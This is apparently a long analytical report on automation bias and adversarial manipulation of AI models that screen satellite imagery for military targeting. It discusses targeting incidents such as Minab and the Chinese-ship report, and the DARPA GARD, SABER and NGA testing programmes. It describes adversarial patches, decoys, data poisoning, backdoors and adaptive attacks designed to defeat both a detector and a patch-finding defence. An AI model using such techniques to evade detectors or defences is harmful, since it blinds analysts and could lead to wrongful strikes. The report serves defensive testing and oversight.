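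Relying on the absence of a detection is often sensible. Suppose 100 of 10,000 tiles contain military activity, and on ordinary imagery the model flags 90 of them along with 410 empty tiles. Only ten of the other 9,500 tiles, or one in 950, then contain activity, which hardly justifies searching each one carefully. Now suppose the adversary alters its equipment, and the model flags only 30 of the 100. About one in 137 unflagged tiles then contains activity, about seven times the rate analysts expect from experience, and nothing on the screen indicates the change.

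People become more careful when they know that software misses things. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* (2007), citing Maltz and Shinar (2003) among its evidence, explains that frequent false alarms make people less inclined to act on an alarm, while frequent misses make them less inclined to trust the absence of one. Yeh's dissertation, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000), found that people noticed more of the unexpected objects near a cued object when the cues were only partly reliable. A radiologist may eventually learn that a patient had cancer, but an analyst may never learn that an apparently empty tile contained a launcher, and so has no reason to become more careful.

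Rarity makes the search harder still. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) notes that people miss a high proportion of targets that seldom appear. After many empty images, a searcher tends to stop looking sooner and to want stronger evidence before reporting anything. A good screening model strengthens this effect because it flags most of the activity, leaving little in the tiles that people search without its help. In the example above, activity appears in one tile in 100 before screening but in only one in 950 of the unflagged tiles. Analysts searching those tiles would probably miss more even if they didn't know a model had already screened them.

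Targets were much more common in most of the experiments than they are in practice. Half of the women in the study by Alberdi and colleagues had cancer, compared with roughly six in 1,000 in routine screening. Military equipment is probably even rarer in a search of a whole region, so analysts, with or without software, may miss a larger share of targets than people did in the laboratory.

### AI-assisted reading in 2025 and 2026

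Breast-screening software is much better than it was in 2004. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's system on 115,973 British mammograms. The system found 54.1 percent of the cancers, compared with 43.7 percent for the first human reader, and raised only slightly more false alarms. When the system later ran at 12 sites, the new images differed enough from the old ones that its threshold needed resetting, although nobody had tried to deceive the software.

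Large studies of people working with AI are also encouraging. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) covered 463,094 women in Germany. With AI support, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back slightly fewer women. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, which may account for some of the difference.

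A Swedish trial, MASAI, avoided that problem by assigning women at random. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of AI-Assisted Mammography and the Systemic Immune-Inflammation Index* (2025) reports that, in the trial's interim results, one radiologist with AI found 20 percent more cancers than two without it. *AI Reads First* (Blackstone, 2026) gives later figures from Sweden, covering 105,934 women, of 29 percent more cancers found and 44 percent less reading.

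Automation bias can exist despite these gains. People who rely on the software may overlook cancers it misses, but overall detection can still improve if the software rarely misses cancers they would have caught without it. An adversary tries to make such misses more common by hiding things from the software that people can still see.

Wrong suggestions from software can mislead even experienced readers. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82 percent of the time after a correct suggestion and 46 percent after a wrong one. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 percent. The experiment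 did not test radiologists without suggestions, so these differences combine the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) examined why radiologists in training changed their assessments after seeing AI output. When they changed their confidence but not their rating, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. The radar observers showed a similar rise in confidence with no gain in accuracy.

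People do not always defer to software, though. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), a second reader reviewed each case after either an AI or another person. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI reading first, at 80.8 percent compared with 85.0 percent, because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold. Many of the AI mistakes that second readers corrected may therefore have been false alarms, and dismissing those is easier than finding something the software left unmarked.

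### From mammograms to satellite images

Pierson's comparison of analysts with radiologists is fair in some respects. Both search cluttered images for small, rare things, both have heavy workloads, and the absence of a mark can reassure either of them. But the percentages from breast screening don't transfer directly to imagery analysis, where some differences would raise them and others would lower them.

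The most important difference is that readers in the British and German studies looked at every woman's images, whereas an analyst may never open a tile the software hasn't flagged. Alberdi and colleagues measured reduced attention, which is a milder problem than no attention.

Analysts who open the tile may have an advantage over radiologists. Cancers that software misses, such as the six invisible ones, are often hard for people to see too, but a manipulated truck may be easy to see, especially with a bright pattern on its roof. In the radar experiment, bad cues did no harm on open ground. A software miss might therefore hurt detection only a little for a patterned truck on a road, but much more for a launcher under trees.

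Modern screening models could also make people more complacent than the software of 2004 did. That software placed about two marks on each case, most of them false, yet readers still seem to have relied on the absence of a mark. They would have better reason to do so with a model that is nearly always right.

*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) describes direct evidence on several of these biases in breast imaging as limited. There is even less evidence on them in imagery analysis. No one appears to have published an experiment in which trained analysts read images altered to defeat a current screening model.

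### What happens to 100 manipulated tiles

Suppose an adversary manipulates its activity in 100 tiles, and unaided analysts who read every tile would find the activity in 80. The screening model flags 30 of the tiles, and analysts confirm 95 percent of those, or 28.5. They also read the other 70 but, reassured by the lack of a flag, notice the activity in only half, or 35. They find 63.5 in total, 16.5 fewer than they would have found without the software.

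In general form,

finds = 100 × [r × c + (1 − r) × t × u]

where r is the model's recall on manipulated activity, c is the share of correct detections that analysts confirm, t is the share of the unflagged tiles they read, and u is the share of the activity in those tiles that they notice.

The result depends heavily on u. Aided analysts do as well as unaided ones only if they notice about 74 percent of the activity in the unflagged tiles. The assumption that u is 50 percent is close to what the mammogram study suggests. The fall from 54 to 33 percent in that study is a loss of about two-fifths, which would reduce 80 percent to 49 percent. With the rough correction for differences between the groups, u would be about 62 percent and the total about 72 percent. If the effect were as small as in the radar experiment, the total would be about 79 percent, and the software would barely reduce the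 share of activity that analysts notice.

All of this assumes that analysts have time to read every tile, which is seldom true of a large region. Suppose they have time for only 20 percent. If they choose tiles at random, without software, they find 16 of the 100. With a model that flags only 30 of the 100, they find 28.5 by checking its detections alone, so even a badly manipulated model can be much better than none.

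Analysts may also have time left to check tiles the software didn't flag. In the earlier example, the manipulated model flags 440 of 10,000 tiles. Analysts who can read 2,000 tiles check those 440 and then 1,560 of the rest, where they find about six more targets.

| How the analysts work | Manipulated tiles found, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Unaided, reading every tile | 80 |
| Aided, reading every tile | 63.5 |
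| Aided, with time for 20 percent of tiles | about 34 |
| Aided, reading only flagged tiles | 28.5 |
| Unaided, with time for 20 percent of tiles | 16 |

Under attack, screening helps when analysts would otherwise leave most of the ground unexamined, but hurts when they would otherwise have read everything, as they might at a small number of important bases. If analysts check only the flagged tiles, screening does more harm than good when they could have read more than about 36 percent of all tiles without it. If they could have read only 20 percent, it does more harm than good when the model's recall on manipulated activity drops below about 17 percent.

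If decoys raised the number of flagged tiles from 440 to 4,000, analysts could check only half of them and would find about 14 of the 100, slightly fewer than the 16 they would find with no software. The comparison also makes screening look better than it is, because it assumes that unaided analysts choose tiles at random. If their knowledge of roads, bases and past activity led them to tiles twice as likely as average to contain something, they would find 32. It may be most sensible for analysts to keep searching the places they would choose themselves and use a model to extend the search to others.

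The example counts only manipulated activity. An agency also has to find the equipment that nobody has altered, and the model may prevent far more misses there than an adversary can cause. But the manipulated tiles are probably not a random sample, because an adversary would make the effort for the things it most wants to hide.

### Reading first and other remedies

The most direct remedy is to have people search an image before they see the model's output. Kunar compared this order with the usual one, in which the model's marks appear with the image. Searching first reduced misses overall without raising more false alarms.

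Under ideal conditions, imagery analysts could find much more if they read all the tiles before seeing the model's output. They find 80 of the 100 unaided. If the model flags 30 percent of the 20 they miss and they confirm 95 percent of those flags, the total rises to 85.7, compared with 63.5 when they see the output first. This assumes that the model is as likely to flag the activity people miss as the activity they find, and that analysts search just as hard when they know software will check their work.

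Telling analysts to examine an image before looking at the software's marks may not be enough. Alberdi and colleagues told film readers to examine the films in the normal way first, but the readers already had the marked printouts beside them. Software could enforce the order by withholding its detections until an analyst has recorded a decision. Letting analysts choose when to see the marks is less promising, because few of Kunar's participants used the software when they had to ask for it.

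Reading images before seeing the model's detections also gives up most of the time that screening saves. An agency could reserve this practice for the few places where a missed launcher would matter most. Elsewhere, it could mix flagged and unflagged tiles in one queue and hide the detections until after a first look. Analysts would not know which tiles the model had flagged, and they would see activity more often than in a queue of only unflagged tiles, which should weaken the rare-target effect. If the agency chose the unflagged tiles at random, the same work would also audit the model.

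Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, found that telling participants about the software's benefits or drawbacks before they began had no effect on over-reliance. A stronger warning with more forceful instructions did reduce it, including when targets were rarer. People may well stop noticing a warning they see every day, so an agency might do better to issue one when it has evidence of new paint or decoys in a particular area.

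Developers have also tried having the software report its own uncertainty. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a mammogram system that indicates how reliable its reading is. Sensitivity (recall) was 93 percent with the system in use, but that figure does not show whether radiologists caught more of what the AI missed. For models that screen intelligence imagery, the usefulness of such a display would depend on the attack. It could alert an analyst to vehicles that score just under the threshold, as in the simulated decal tests by Shrestha and colleagues, but not to aircraft whose scores fall almost to zero, as in the Dutch tests.

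## How a screening error reaches a targeting decision

When both the software and the analysts miss a launcher, the error passes to people who never see the image. Collection managers decide what satellites photograph next, database staff keep records of known sites, and targeting staff use those records to choose what to strike. Each group relies on information from the one before it.

### How a missed launcher becomes an empty site

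Suppose a crew parks a launcher in a disused quarry and covers it so that a screening model scores it at 0.44, below the threshold of 0.5. The software sends nothing to the analysts, so nobody writes a report. Without a report, collection managers have no reason to order a closer image or one from another angle. The database still lists the quarry as disused. A month later, a planner looks up the quarry and finds that satellites have photographed it ten times without a detection.

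The planner may take this as evidence that the quarry is empty. Let π be the chance, before any images, that a launcher is there, and r the model's recall. If the model raises no false alarms at the quarry, then after one image without a detection

chance that a launcher is there = π × (1 − r) ÷ [π × (1 − r) + (1 − π)]

With π at 30 percent and recall at 90 percent, the chance falls to 4 percent. But if the cover has cut the model's recall to 10 percent, the chance falls only to 28 percent. The planner cannot know which recall figure applies.

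Ten images in which the model finds no launcher may be little better evidence of its absence than one, because a cover that defeats the model on one pass will probably defeat it on the next. If each image gave the model an independent 90 percent chance of finding the launcher, the chance that it was there after ten misses would be less than one in a billion.

Change detection can make the miss permanent. Suppose the software compares each image with the previous one, and the launcher arrives between Monday's pass and Tuesday's. If the software misses the change on Tuesday, later comparisons won't reveal it, because the launcher will be in both images. Comparing each new image with a much older one would keep the difference visible, but the software would also flag every new shed and ploughed field. An agency could use a recent image for daily warning and an older one for occasional checks.

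The miss also affects later training and testing if the agency uses its current model to label new images. Suppose an archive contains 1,000 vehicles, and the agency labels only the 900 that the model flagged. The model will then appear to have 100 percent recall on that archive. A better model that finds the same 900 and another 40 will appear to raise 40 false alarms, and the agency might reject it for that reason.

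### How a false alarm becomes a target

A false alarm passes through the same people, but they can examine it, whereas they never get to check the hidden launcher. Suppose a decoy in the quarry scores 0.58. An analyst opens the tile and reports a probable launcher, a collection manager orders another image, and database staff create an entry that targeting staff can use. If three people along the way each have an independent 70 percent chance of spotting the mistake, all three miss it 0.3³ = 2.7 percent of the time.

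A false alarm that isn't caught can seem more certain at each step. A detection the model scored at 0.58 may become "probable launcher" in the report and "launcher" on the map. The entry can also stay on the map after the decoy is gone, until someone finds a reason to delete it. Even the original score can be misleading. The Air Force Times describes an experimental US Air Force targeting system that in 2021 was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 percent confidence.

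Three incidents show how wrong or incomplete intelligence, once in the system, can reach a targeting decision. No public account of these incidents reports that an adversary manipulated imagery or software to cause the errors.

### Barisha, 2019

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Nearby, US helicopters attacked a vehicle carrying three men home from work at an olive press. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm, he later told NPR. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

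Maven's part in the strike became public only in 2026, in Manson's book on the programme. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian-harm monitoring group Airwars, recounts that Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and that the ground commander then called in the strike. The military has not publicly confirmed that the detection led to the strike.

If the account is right, Maven made no screening error, because there was a vehicle on the road. The mistake was in judging who was inside it, which the label "vehicle" could not show. Most American surveillance was aimed at the compound, so there was little to check the detection against. Better recall would not have helped, and might have given the commander more vehicles to judge in the same few minutes.

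A US military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether particular strikes had used AI, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike* (2026). Without a record of which detections fed into a strike, investigators could not trace a mistaken strike back to a manipulated model.

Shabibi also examined Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and reports that civilian harm rose afterward. The rise can't be attributed to the software, because the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes there earlier that year and was carrying out more of them.

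### Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from at least 165 to 182, most of them children. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported that a preliminary American assessment found the United States at fault.

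The building had once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door. Satellite images from 2013 show roads joining it to the base, but by September 2016 it was partitioned off, according to TribLive. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI* reports that an outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from as early as 2017.

Twenty-five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to the Pentagon in July 2026 about press reports that an analyst had noted in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school. The analyst entered the note in a tool that was not connected to the authoritative targeting database. People reviewed the site several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database.

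That database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual input, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the *Los Angeles Times*. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

A last safeguard also failed, apparently because people overrode it rather than because the software malfunctioned. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* explains that the software in which staff develop targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency", according to CNN's sources in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

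AI's role is much less clear. Anthropic's Claude model, running inside the Maven Smart System, reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. More than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had been used to identify the school as a target. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, declined to comment.

According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, a preliminary Central Command assessment found that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. The same article calls AI's role unclear and cites officials who told the *New York Times* that human error was more likely the cause. The two accounts are compatible, because software can put an outdated entry on a target list without having created the entry. No account describes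 a screening model misreading an image of the school.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former officials blamed the people who had compiled target lists over many years. It adds that reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the last day or two before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they would have asked for software to compare old and new images. Under that procedure, the software helps only after a person has become suspicious, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for the comparison in this case.

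Whether AI would have avoided this mistake, as Albergotti argues it probably would have, depends on which images it compared. Software could have detected a new wall and a separate entrance by comparing an image from 2013 with one from 2026, but it would have found neither by comparing January 2026 with February 2026, because both images already contained them.

People can make the same mistake. In *Oops we did it again*, the pseudonymous commentator dolos suspects that analysts reviewing another Iranian site, at Lamerd, marked it "no change" because they did not know that one corner had become a school. This is conjecture, but a reviewer who compares only recent images could easily miss such a change.

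The Pentagon has been slow to examine what went wrong. According to Cohen, by early July it had not ordered the third stage of its usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. An official replied that an independent investigation was meant to replace that stage. President Trump suggested without evidence that pictures of American missile fragments at the school might be "AI generated". His allegation concerns evidence gathered after the strike, not the intelligence that led to it.

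### The Chinese ship, 2026

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, the CNN article that revealed the episode (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

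*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

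The story relies on four anonymous sources. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying and that Central Command did not immediately respond to questions about it. AI's part is clearer here than in the other two incidents because the sources say the report originated with the chatbot's wrong answer, though the article does not mention imagery or a screening model.

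The officials found the error by going back to the intelligence behind the report. Reading the report more carefully might not have been enough, because its familiar format did not show where the claim came from. They also had a strong reason to check, since they were looking into an operation that one source said "almost started a war". A report that a ship carried nothing unusual would not have led to an operation, and probably no one would have gone back to check it.

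The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before and that the military has no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in identifying and choosing targets. The check that prevented the boarding therefore seems to have depended on the judgement of particular officials.

### Speed and human review

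Critics argue that a person can approve a strike without being able to question the intelligence behind it. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She doubted that someone supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation in time (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

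Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the same hearing that statistical AI can give very different outputs after small changes in its input. Adversarial patterns exploit this weakness. He wanted policymakers to ask whether investigators can audit a system's decisions afterwards.

The military says that people remain in charge. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Karen Gibson, a retired general and former intelligence director at Central Command, said that a commander would always be responsible, "not a machine or a software engineer". Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads the command, said in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now! that AI tools help his forces sift vast amounts of data in seconds.

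Gibson's point about responsibility is sound, but it doesn't address Mysyshyn's. A commander can be fully accountable for a strike and still have no way to tell that a model missed something or that a database entry was wrong.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or one every 86 seconds. Staff had prepared many of those targets long before, so that interval is not how long anyone had to review each one. The mistake at Minab had been in the database for years, so a slower first day would not have removed it. But the reported reason for bypassing the alerts was haste, so the incident supports the critics on that point.

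Review also requires enough staff. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one, according to a Politico report cited by the Air Force Times. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and Maven's founding director, told the *Los Angeles Times* that targeting had withered as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. He also said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

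The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, whether or not they use software, and what is feasible depends on the information, time and technology available, as the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog explains. A good deal of information was available about the school at Minab, which had a website and had been visible online for years, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the United States clearly had not taken all feasible precautions.

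### When two sources share one detection

A second source is the usual safeguard against a wrong report, but two reports can come from the same detection. Suppose a model mistakes a decoy for a launcher. One analyst reports it, and the detection also appears on a shared map. An analyst at another command sees the map and writes a separate report. A targeting officer then has two reports from two organisations, both based on the same image of the decoy.

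The difference can be large. If L₁ and L₂ are how many times likelier each report is when a launcher is present than when it is absent, and the reports are independent, then

odds after both reports = odds before × L₁ × L₂

Suppose the initial odds that a launcher is real are 1 to 9, a 10 percent chance, and each report is nine times as likely if the launcher is real as if it is not. One report raises the chance to 50 percent, and a second, independent report raises it to 90 percent. If the second report only repeats the first, the chance stays at 50 percent, though the officer may believe it is 90 percent.

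Confirmation from a second sensor may not be independent of the first. A decoy with a metallic skin, for example, can deceive both a camera and a radar satellite. A second satellite also adds little protection if the same model screens both images, or if the analyst reading the second image already expects to see a launcher.

Analysts can also lose track of a source when a language model rewords a report so thoroughly that nobody recognises it. If another analyst's chatbot had retrieved the false report about the Chinese ship, it might have presented the claim as confirmation, though nobody has reported that this happened.

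Analysts can check whether a second source is independent by asking if it would have reported the launcher without the first detection. An intercepted radio call from the launcher's crew would count as independent unless the adversary staged it, but a report copied from the map would only repeat the first detection.

Repeated reviews can fail in the same way. If five reviewers each had an independent 50 percent chance of recognising the Minab school, all five would miss it about 3 percent of the time. But if they all start from a record that calls the building a naval facility, and check only whether it is still standing, five reviews may be little better than one. Public accounts don't explain why the reviews at Minab failed to change the database.

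### Dates, fresh images and second sources

A date on a database entry is the easiest check, but it helps only if it records the right event. The quarry's entry could correctly list yesterday as the date of the last satellite image, even if no person had looked at the site for a year. Separate dates for the last image, the last software screening and the last human examination would reveal the gap. At Minab, an entry that also showed when somebody had last confirmed the building's use might have been harder to dismiss than a general warning about old intelligence, though commanders would still have had to act on it.

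A fresh image helps most against an outdated entry, if someone compares it with the image the entry was based on. It helps less against manipulation, because the quarry's cover will still be there. To catch manipulation, a person has to read the new image, or the image has to come from a type of sensor that the cover does not affect.

An independent second source can catch both false and missed detections. For example, a launcher that the model misses may still use its radio or need fuel. But a missed detection gives analysts no reason to consult a second source, so agencies would have to order some checks at random, or at places where an adversary would have good reason to hide something.

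Some targeting experts want software to compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send any anomalies to a person, according to The Decoder. This might well have flagged the school at Minab. An adversary could abuse it by adding a false school to a public map beside a real launcher. The person who receives the anomaly would need more than the map listing to establish whether any children are there.

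## How screening systems are tested against manipulation

The owner of a screening model can estimate what share of hidden launchers it flags by hiding vehicles and counting how many it finds. A planner who sees only that a quarry is listed as empty cannot tell whether that share is 90 percent or 10 percent. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's long-term research agency, paid for software for this kind of testing in a programme called GARD. Its newer programme, SABER, involves attacking whole vehicles and drones in the field. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) has its own scheme for accrediting computer vision models. Only GARD seems to have produced figures that outsiders can examine.

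### GARD and its test software

DARPA's *GARD* (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) explains that defences tended to work only against particular attacks, and that researchers often judged them by simple measures that might have little to do with security. A team from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google therefore built shared test resources. The main one is Armory, a program that runs a chosen attack against a chosen model, with or without a defence, and records the damage.

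DARPA released Armory to the public in December 2021. Bruce Draper, who ran GARD, compared the decision to cryptography, where methods have improved because anyone may try to break them (DARPA, 2021). The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office later received GARD's defensive tools, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*. Armory continues as a more general software library (Ecosyste.ms, *armory-testbed*).

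Several of the ready-made tests in Armory's *Scenarios* use overhead images. One uses about 19,000 test tiles from the xView satellite collection, with 62 object classes, and assumes an attacker who wants to disable detection. Another uses simulated overhead scenes and adds each patch with matching lighting to imitate a printed patch. Armory also has backdoor tests, including one in which objects disappear from a detector's output.

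Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* gives results for the simulated scenes. The figures below are for a detector with no defence, tested on 20 images.

| Attack | Objects found and correctly labelled | False detections per image | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 3.1 | 65% |
| Robust DPatch | 57% | 16.9 | 43% |
| Adversarial Patch | 19% | 56.1 | 5% |

Robust DPatch mostly caused false alarms. The detector still found 57 percent of the objects, but it made more than five times as many false detections. The other attack both hid objects and caused false alarms. Average precision alone could not show whether an attack had made the detector miss vehicles or report false ones.

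Under the stronger attack, the detector would find at most 19 percent of objects at its usual rate of about three false detections per image, because raising the threshold to return to that rate could not increase the share of objects found. In practice, 56 false detections in one image might prompt an analyst to look at it.

The satellite results are older and harder to interpret. In Armory's *xView Object Detection Baseline Evaluation* (2021), patches cut average precision on 100 tiles from 28.4 percent to between 7.1 and 19.3 percent, depending on the attack and patch size. At xView's usual resolution, those patches would measure 15 to 30 metres on each side. The published table has no results for random patterns of the same size for comparison.

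A third test used a model that combines SAR and optical images to label types of land. It was right 58.3 percent of the time on ordinary images. When the attacker altered 5 percent of either the SAR or the optical image, but not both, accuracy fell to zero (Armory, *So2Sat Multimodal Image Classification Baseline Evaluation*). NGA is developing models that combine sensors, partly so that analysis can continue when cloud or darkness spoils the images from one of them (SpaceNews, *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*). A model that copes with cloud may still fail when someone deliberately alters one input. However, the attack changed the image file and the model labelled whole scenes, so the result may not apply to a launcher hidden under a net.

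### Attacks that take the defence into account

Testers can easily overrate a defence if they try only patterns computed before the defence existed. DARPA lists this among the common failures GARD's researchers saw. Developers often believed a defence would work against many attacks, then found that a slight variation defeated it. A fair test uses an adaptive attack, which the tester designs with knowledge of the defence.

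Suppose an agency adds a second model that looks for patches, as Van Etten did. If testers compute patterns against the vehicle detector alone, they learn only whether the second model recognises patterns that nobody designed to fool it. An adaptive search would look for a pattern that lowers both scores:

minimise: vehicle detector's score + c × patch finder's score

where c sets how much the second score counts. The resulting pattern may hide vehicles less well, because it has to satisfy two models. That is useful to know, since the defence has then made the attack harder even if it has not stopped it.

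A defence can also seem stronger than it is if the attack used to test it doesn't account for how the defence works. Armory's standard defence compresses each image before the detector sees it. To attack through the compression, a program has to calculate how each change in the original image alters the detector's final score. For one attack, the available software could not do this, and Armory's developers left the defended results blank. An attack that ignored the compression might have failed for that reason alone, making the defence look better than it was.

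Google contributed a set of "test dummies" to GARD. These are defences with known flaws, built on ideas that developers commonly try, and evaluators can practise breaking them. An agency could also use them to choose its testers, since a team that cannot break a defence known to be broken should not certify a new one.

Printed patches are harder to adapt to a new defence because testers cannot redesign the pattern in an existing photograph. GARD's APRICOT collection contains more than 1,000 photographs of real printed patches in ordinary scenes. For a later collection, photographers put blank green panels in 15 scenes and took pictures from several distances, heights and angles. Software can draw a new pattern onto each panel with suitable lighting, which allows an adaptive attack, though the printing and the camera are still simulated.

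### SABER's field exercises

Most attacks before the SABER program (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) took place in laboratories where researchers controlled the data and could inspect the model, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). DARPA's *SABER* concludes that the risks to systems in the field "remain largely unknown", and the program tries to close that gap.

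The programme plans two nine-month exercises, each with four experiments lasting about a week. In the first, a red team (testers who play the adversary) tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle travelling to a destination. In the second, it tries to make small helicopter-like drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance. The red team can use printed patches, computer intrusion and radio or light emissions, but the attack must work through the AI, so simply taking over the vehicle's steering would not count.

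*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) identifies eight points where an adversary might attack a battlefield AI system, from the scene in front of the sensor to the database of training images. Bastian is an army officer who manages the SABER programme. Its exercises include a working pipeline for retraining models, so the red team can try to poison the training data and see whether this affects the vehicle.

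DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), does not promise the red team passwords, preinstalled backdoors or model values in advance. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the exercises will compare white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access. With hidden-box access, the attacker presumably cannot even submit images and see the results, which is probably the position a foreign army would be in against a classified screening model. By attacking the same system at each level, SABER could measure how much secrecy protects it, which RAND measured only on small everyday pictures.

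DARPA scores the red team with a single number:

effectiveness = 1 ÷ (a × P + b × T + c × C)

In the red-team score, P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of the attack on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights a, b and c add up to 1. The target is for the score to rise 40 percent above its value in the first experiment by the end of each exercise. But the red team could reach the target without reducing the system's performance any further. If the weights are equal and P, T and C all start at 0.6, the score is 1.67. Cutting T and C to 0.34 while P stays at 0.6 raises the score to 2.34, a gain of 40 percent. A faster, cheaper attack is a greater threat, so the score makes sense as a measure of red teams, but someone deciding whether to trust the system would still need to see P separately.

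SABER does not test satellite screening. The drone exercise is the closest to it, because a reconnaissance drone also has to find objects in images taken from above, but the drone flies low and can see a vehicle from many angles. DARPA also excludes work on defences against attacks from the programme, although the red team will tell the system's developers what it finds.

No results from the exercises appear to be public. Lockheed Martin received $4.7 million for SABER on 1 February 2026 (BidPulsar (2026)), and BAE Systems received $3.9 million the same day (SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026)). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. If the planned 24 months began in February 2026, the programme will run until early 2028. Participants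 in the exercises need Secret clearances, and DARPA must approve anything they publish, so outsiders may learn little even after the programme ends.

### NGA's accreditation of models

NGA's scheme is the most relevant to imagery analysts, but the least is known about how it addresses manipulation. In 2024 the agency launched a pilot called Accreditation of GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) AI Models, or AGAIM. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that Whitworth presented it to reporters as the start of a government standard for the robustness and reliability of computer vision models.

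In its announcement, NGA (2024) says that accreditation "evaluates the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures". By that description, NGA reviews how a developer builds and tests a model, which may or may not include attacking the model. The announcement mentions risk management and a standard evaluation framework, but does not include a specific attack, a minimum recall or any results. When NGA named its first chief AI officer, it described the pilot's aims as reliability, safety and trustworthiness, but did not say how it measures them.

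In May 2026, SpaceNews reported that NGA was inviting companies to a 90-day process to validate their computer vision models. Companies that pass could have an advantage in winning government contracts because buyers would regard their models as vetted for operations. It is unclear whether the process uses the AGAIM framework, how many models have passed, or whether validation includes attempts to deceive them.

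Reviewing a company's procedures instead of testing one finished model could avoid the frozen models that Pierson complains about. If NGA trusted the procedures, the company could retrain its model for new paint and test it again without restarting the approval. But retraining can also introduce a backdoor, so a sound procedure would have to check for one each time, with the difficulties that TrojAI found.

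Ninety days is long enough to test many digital attacks but short for testing physical ones. According to Pierson, models used for targeting need validation "across sensors, conditions, and time". A company that entered the process in May would finish before winter, and Maven's accuracy on tanks once halved in snow. Testers could use archived winter images of ordinary vehicles, but they probably have few of vehicles altered to deceive the model.

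### Designing a sound test

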